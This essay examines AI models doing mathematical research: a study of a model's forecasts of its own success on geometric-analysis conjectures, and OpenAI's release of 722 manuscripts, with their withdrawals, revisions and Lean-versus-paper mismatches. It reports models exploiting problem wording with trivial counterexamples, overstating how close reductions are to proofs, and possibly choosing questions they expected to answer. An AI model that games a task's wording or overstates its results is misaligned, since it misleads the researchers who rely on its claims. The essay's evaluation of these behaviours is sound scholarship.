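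### Did higher forecasts mean more successes?

The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. The solved problems had an average forecast of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the others.

The model solved four of the 17 problems that it had rated at 0.75 or above (23.5%), but only five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for 17 problems would have got four solutions by following the forecasts and, on average, fewer than two by choosing at random. The difference is even larger with a threshold of 0.70, where the model solved six of the 26 problems above it (23.1%) and three of the 61 below (4.9%).

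These results are uncertain because there were only nine successes. A random choice of 17 problems would include at least four of the solved ones about 7% of the time. A standard approximation, which is not in the paper, gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.51, hardly better than chance, to about 0.91.

Even that range is too narrow, because several problems were closely related. One compactness argument solved both L6 and L7, and one method of simplifying equations solved L8, L9 and L10, so the nine successes come from only six families of problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5.

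This calculation used all 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, for which the AUROC is 0.718. If each family of linked successes counts only once, the AUROC falls to about 0.67, which can be calculated from the published forecasts. The AUROC also depends on what counts as a solution, and treating the answers to L2 and L30 as successes lowers it to 0.66.

Simply ranking every lesser-known problem above every better-known one, without using the forecasts, would have worked just as well, with an AUROC of 0.72. The model solved eight of the 46 lesser-known problems still open at the time of the forecasts, but only one of the 46 better-known ones. The forecasts seem to add something to this ranking, since their AUROC among the lesser-known problems alone is 0.73. Among the better-known problems it is 0.17, but that figure depends on a single success, which the model had rated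 at the minimum of 0.50.

Unequal effort is a more serious concern, because extra work on the problems the model rated highly could make its forecasts come true. Suppose every problem has a 5% chance of being solved in any one session, and the model spends five sessions on each problem it rated highly and one on each of the rest. It will solve about 23% of the first group and 5% of the second, close to the rates in the study, even though all the problems are equally hard. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether effort was comparable across problems, and that their results therefore don't prove that following the forecasts would save computing time.

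It is also unclear what the model was forecasting. The paper describes the target as success in one or two focused sessions, but the original list had a horizon of several weeks. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this ambiguity on their Erdős problems by giving every conjecture the same limits on money and time. Asking for forecasts before a run like theirs would be a cleaner test, but an AUROC can't be calculated without at least one success, and GPT-5.6 Sol settled none of their conjectures.

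### Reductions mistaken for proofs

Khaitan and colleagues think the model was overconfident because it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from another, usually simpler, claim. This is progress, but the remaining claim can be as hard to prove as the original.

The model gave its highest forecast among the 87 problems, 0.90, to L27, where the task was to find the index of a particular surface in higher dimensions. The index counts the independent ways of deforming the surface that reduce its area. The model reduced the problem to a set of inequalities but could not prove them in every case. It gave 0.85 to L32, where the task was to prove that another surface has an index of exactly four. It reduced this problem to showing that two explicit expressions have the right sign. A Lean file confirms the reduction, but the signs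 remain unproved.

In other cases, numerical calculations were misleading. A quantity that had to be positive was well above zero at first but shrank to zero as a parameter approached an extreme value. Badly worded sources and out-of-date literature also made some problems look closer to a solution than they were.

This diagnosis could explain why the forecasts were much too high but still somewhat informative. The model's successes also began with a promising idea, such as the compactness argument for L6 and L7. If the model can recognize problems that have a promising reduction, it will give higher forecasts to the kind of problem it sometimes solves. But suppose it is 90% sure that its reduction is correct but has only a 12% chance of proving what remains. Its chance of success is then about 11%, and a forecast close to 90% would leave out the second step.

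Khaitan and colleagues support this account with only a handful of examples and don't say how many of the 78 failures fit it. Asking the model in advance for two probabilities, one for the reduction and one for the remaining step, would test the account directly. If it is right, the first probability should be fairly accurate and the second much too high.

### Similar results elsewhere

Nobody seems to have repeated the study yet. Khaitan and colleagues suggest trying it with Claude Fable 5.1, since they chose their model from experience and did not compare it with others.

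However, models are often overconfident yet have some ability to rank tasks by their chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, which is worrying for research problems that take days.

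*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison on open problems. It took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, so the models did not choose their own problems. Three GPT models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra Pro, worked on them in turn. Each later model received the unresolved problems and the earlier attempts. Together they proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples.

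A success rate of over 60% would be far higher than the 10% on geometric analysis, but no expert has checked these proposals. Many of the counterexamples also resemble the answer to L2. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The models proposed these even though they had been told to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. Some of the proofs were not new, because papers published after the conjectures had already settled them. The nine successes in geometric analysis could include similar rediscoveries. Khaitan and colleagues say that ruling this out would require uniform, dated literature searches.

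A GPT model had also scored each of the 200 conjectures in advance for how likely it was to be solved soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. Because the model wasn't forecasting its own success, the result suggests that some of the ranking ability comes from recognizing which problems look approachable to anyone.

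Jenne and colleagues also found that unresolved attempts with more proved intermediate results were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round. The attempts typically proved five to eight of these results each, and reading them gave the impression that a solution was close. This pattern fits the diagnosis of reductions mistaken for proofs.

### Choosing a problem and judging a proof

The model made all its forecasts before the attempts, so the AUROC of 0.714 measures how well it predicted which conjectures would be solved, not whether it can tell a correct finished proof from a wrong one.

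By the end of the attempts, the model's claims were much more reliable than its forecasts. On the 92 problems that were open at the time, it gave 11 answers, of which nine were right and two exploited the problems' wording. For 75 others, it claimed only partial progress, although it had expected to solve more than half of them. But other copies of the model had reviewed the answers and Lean had checked them, so their reliability can't be credited to the model's own confidence. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many claimed proofs the reviewing copies rejected.

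Jenne and colleagues had a new copy of the model that produced each proposal check it, and 84% of the proposals passed. No expert verdicts or Lean proofs show whether the reviewer was right, and it may make the same mistakes as the solver.

A proper test would combine the two designs. The model would write several drafts for each problem and state its confidence in each draft before any review. Lean or a group of experts would then check all the drafts, including those the model's reviewers had rejected.

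## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, organized into 372 groups of related results. Most of the work came from a model that the company has not named or made available. Outsiders have neither a forecast nor an outcome for most of the results, whereas Khaitan and colleagues had both for each of the 87 conjectures in their main analysis.

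### The problems and the claims

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI tested the model on roughly 4,000 problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy. A group of results can contain a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

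The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". OpenAI gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a similar instruction in First Proof. Such a prompt discourages the model from abstaining, so a manuscript that reads like a complete proof is only weak evidence that the model was confident.

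The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the model's 199-page paper rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below $x$ would then differ from the predicted number by roughly $x^{7/8}$ at most. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. This result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper to make it easier to read.

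Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which a simple verifier program cannot check. The table converts these percentages into counts, assuming one problem and one main result per group.

| | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
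|---|---|---|
| Groups of results published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions claimed | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Main results with a Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

None of these shares is a reliable success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out correct solutions to minor problems. The list of problems may also have favoured the model. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports these comments and says that OpenAI did not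 answer the magazine's question about this. A model that writes its own questions can choose ones it expects to answer, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did in geometric analysis.

### What readers know about each manuscript

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the results are at different stages of verification and roughly 42% of the main ones have Lean proofs. For individual results, Leech and colleagues link to a Lean page for the zeta function result, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) cites a document on the "Lean formalization scope" of a result about hyperbolic groups.

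Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the published descriptions of the repository mention confidence figures for individual manuscripts, or labels showing how thoroughly people have checked those without Lean proofs. Readers can therefore tell which results have a Lean proof, but they have little basis for ranking the roughly 216 main results that lack one.

Computing time might have helped tell correct manuscripts from wrong ones. In First Proof, two of the four systems were right more often on problems where they used little computing time. OpenAI published only the average computing time, so nobody can test whether the same is true of its manuscripts.

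A record of the model's own checking might have been more useful for showing whether it recognized its mistakes. Mowshowitz says its reasoning summaries show that it spent much of its effort on verification, so it must have judged many of its own drafts. However, OpenAI published summaries for only ten groups of results.

A manuscript that depends on others can also be less reliable than it looks. One 62-page paper in the release claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other new results in the release that no one has confirmed. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

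### Corrections, and why they don't give an error rate

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which showed the danger of relying on other manuscripts. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating one obsolete citation.

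Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits its own internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, says that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. If OpenAI is right, it was still finding serious errors after publication. According to Mowshowitz, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

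Infobae's 29 November article still gives the number of withdrawals as three. It also cites an article in The Conversation, an outlet for academics, which said that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions. Those manuscripts may be among the 14.

OSVerify, a proof-checking system, found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. The preprints cover famous problems such as the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which OpenAI also claims to solve in the October release, but it is unclear how many of the eleven are among the 722 manuscripts.

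Other readers are looking for ideas rather than errors. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups and corrected some statements, assumptions and counts. Xie did not certify the proofs or establish who first discovered the results. Who discovered them first still matters, because OpenAI staff mistook published solutions for new ones in October 2025.

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, and adding the 14 revisions gives 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the manuscripts have been checked thoroughly. If 10% of the 216 main results without Lean proofs were fatally flawed and experts had fully checked 30 of the 216, they would expect to find about three flawed results. They would also find about three if they had checked all 216 and the true rate was 1.4%.

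The known errors also differ greatly in importance. One sign error accounts for all three withdrawals, while the revisions include an outdated citation.

Mowshowitz argues that the model's verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more if it weren't. This is a fair point about the famous results, which attract the most readers, but a weaker one about the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

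Refereeing a random sample of the results without Lean proofs would give a usable estimate of the share with fatal errors. If referees thoroughly checked 30 of them and found no fatal errors, that share would probably be below 10%.

### One model's disbelief in another's proof

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University in Australia, used ChatGPT to check one of the prominent results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, which summarizes her article in The Conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's response was that the result was a serious hallucination and that nobody should cite it, submit it for publication or circulate it as a proof without a full expert audit.

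The summary does not name the result, so it is unknown whether anyone has since confirmed or refuted it. It also does not indicate whether GPT-5.6 Sol identified a particular step that fails. A mathematician could check such a step without trusting the model's overall assessment.

The weight the opinion deserves depends on how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejects correct results of this kind. For example, if a result has an 80% chance of being correct, and a model rejects 90% of wrong results and 60% of correct ones, a rejection lowers that chance only to 73%. If the model instead rejects 10% of correct results, a rejection lowers the chance to 31%.

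GPT-5.6 Sol's actual rates on these manuscripts are unknown, but there is some reason to expect many mistaken rejections. Mowshowitz reports that when people described the release to AI models as a hypothetical, some considered it impossible. A model with that view would have low confidence in a correct proof before reading it, because the claim was unfamiliar.

The repository could support a better test. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, so researchers could mix the faulty versions with manuscripts whose main results have Lean proofs, remove all signs of where the papers came from, and see which ones GPT-5.6 Sol rejects. Experts would still have to check the written arguments in the manuscripts with Lean proofs, because a Lean proof can show that a theorem is true even when the paper's own argument for it is wrong.

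### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code

Such a mismatch appeared in OpenAI's best-known proof, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether this can happen.

In the proof, a vortex forms and intensifies until the flow develops a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a smooth solution. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and that writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently" been solved but that mathematicians still had to examine the proof.

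There is also a dispute about whether the proof is entirely new. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this, and the Lean proof cannot help settle the dispute.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with the paper. They begin with a simpler case, the theorem that

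$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They wrote a false proof that factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This cannot be right, because at $x = 0$ it gives −1, while $p(0) = 1$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

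In the Navier–Stokes paper, one mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma deals with an equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction and the functions repeat in two dimensions. The paper claims to control $m$ derivatives of the solution using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest theorem in the Lean code needs $m+5$ derivatives. The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves of different frequencies $k$. In the paper's proof, three factors affect the size of each wave, up to a constant:

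- Having $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ under control makes the wave shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$.
- Solving the equation can enlarge it by a factor of $1+|k|$.
- Taking $m$ derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor of $(1+|k|)^m$.

Multiplying these gives

$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}\,(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^m = (1+|k|)^{-3}$$

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite because the exponent 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4, so it needs one more derivative. By this calculation, the paper's bound also looks right, but Lean has checked only the weaker bound.

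Another mismatch, in the bound on a pressure term, is harder to reconcile. The Lean code's bound contains a quantity missing from the paper's, and its proof uses a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other, because the Lean code only shows that the theorem is correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving ambiguities is in general even harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This argument concerns the hardest cases, so we can infer little from it about how often translations of real papers go wrong.

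Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the team, believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. This is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra also changed the argument in the simpler example. But if OpenAI is right, Lean has verified a different proof from the one in the paper.

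The October manuscripts may contain similar mismatches. A mathematician who takes a lemma from one of them cannot assume that Lean has checked it, even if the main theorem has a Lean proof. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem's Lean statement matches the intended problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this for the Lean proofs. This check should be easy for the zeta function result, whose Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

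### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is, roughly, that a set containing a line segment in every direction cannot be too small. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions.

Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true and used it to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms. If it is false, those arguments no longer work.

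The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation. The Clay prize problem on the theory also asks for a proof that it has a "mass gap", a nonzero minimum difference in energy between empty space and any other state.

As of early November, OpenAI had released the model's output on Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so experts could start examining it. It had not released the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with that proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, outsiders cannot check the proof for errors themselves.

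### What to publish, and when

Before the October release, OpenAI helped assemble the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group published recommendations for AI companies on 29 September, and OpenAI says it drew on them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and Mediafax describe several of the recommendations, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* lists some that OpenAI did not follow.

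| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Publish results promptly | Released the manuscripts on 6 October, after saying in September that it had solved more than 100 open problems |
| Describe the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Published ten, according to Leech and colleagues, or none, according to Engadget |
| Report the computation used | Gave an average, with no figure for each problem |
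| Provide formal proofs where possible | Provided them for about 42% of the main results |

Engadget also says the group confirmed the results, but Mediafax reports that the group said its involvement was not a validation. The group called publication a first step towards human understanding of the results.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have first announced only the results that had Lean proofs. The first announcement would then have contained about 156 main results and none of the withdrawn manuscripts. Some of the other results might have been delayed only briefly, since the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours to write and check in Lean, but those that rely on theorems missing from Mathlib could take much longer.

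OpenAI published the manuscripts mainly because it wants the results to lead to further progress. It promises to add more Lean proofs and to pay for workshops and conferences about the major results. Early publication lets specialists begin using and correcting the work. OpenAI could have kept this advantage and answered much of Townsend's objection by publishing everything but announcing only the verified results.

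Many mathematicians welcomed the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the zeta function result would get "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Steven Strogatz was especially impressed by a claim that the number of steps needed to multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly like $n^{2.25}$, down from the previous record of about $n^{2.37}$. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said that the release had begun "a new era". Kontorovich's praise has the firmer basis, because the zeta function result has a Lean proof whose statement is short enough to check.

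The Association for Human Mathematics called OpenAI's release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao shared the statement.

The quality of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some manuscripts as "AI slop" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the citations of other people's work were better in the papers he looked at. A badly written proof can still be correct, but it takes longer to check, and referees are less likely to agree to review it.

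Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, although he thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He wants OpenAI to release the model so that others can reproduce its results, and to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

Those failures would be especially useful for testing the model's confidence if OpenAI also published what the model had claimed about each one. The 722 manuscripts alone don't show how often the model's claims were right. Suppose all 372 published results are correct. If the model reported failure on every other problem, all its claims were right. If it also claimed to have solved 2,000 other problems and OpenAI rejected those proofs, only 16% of its claims were right.
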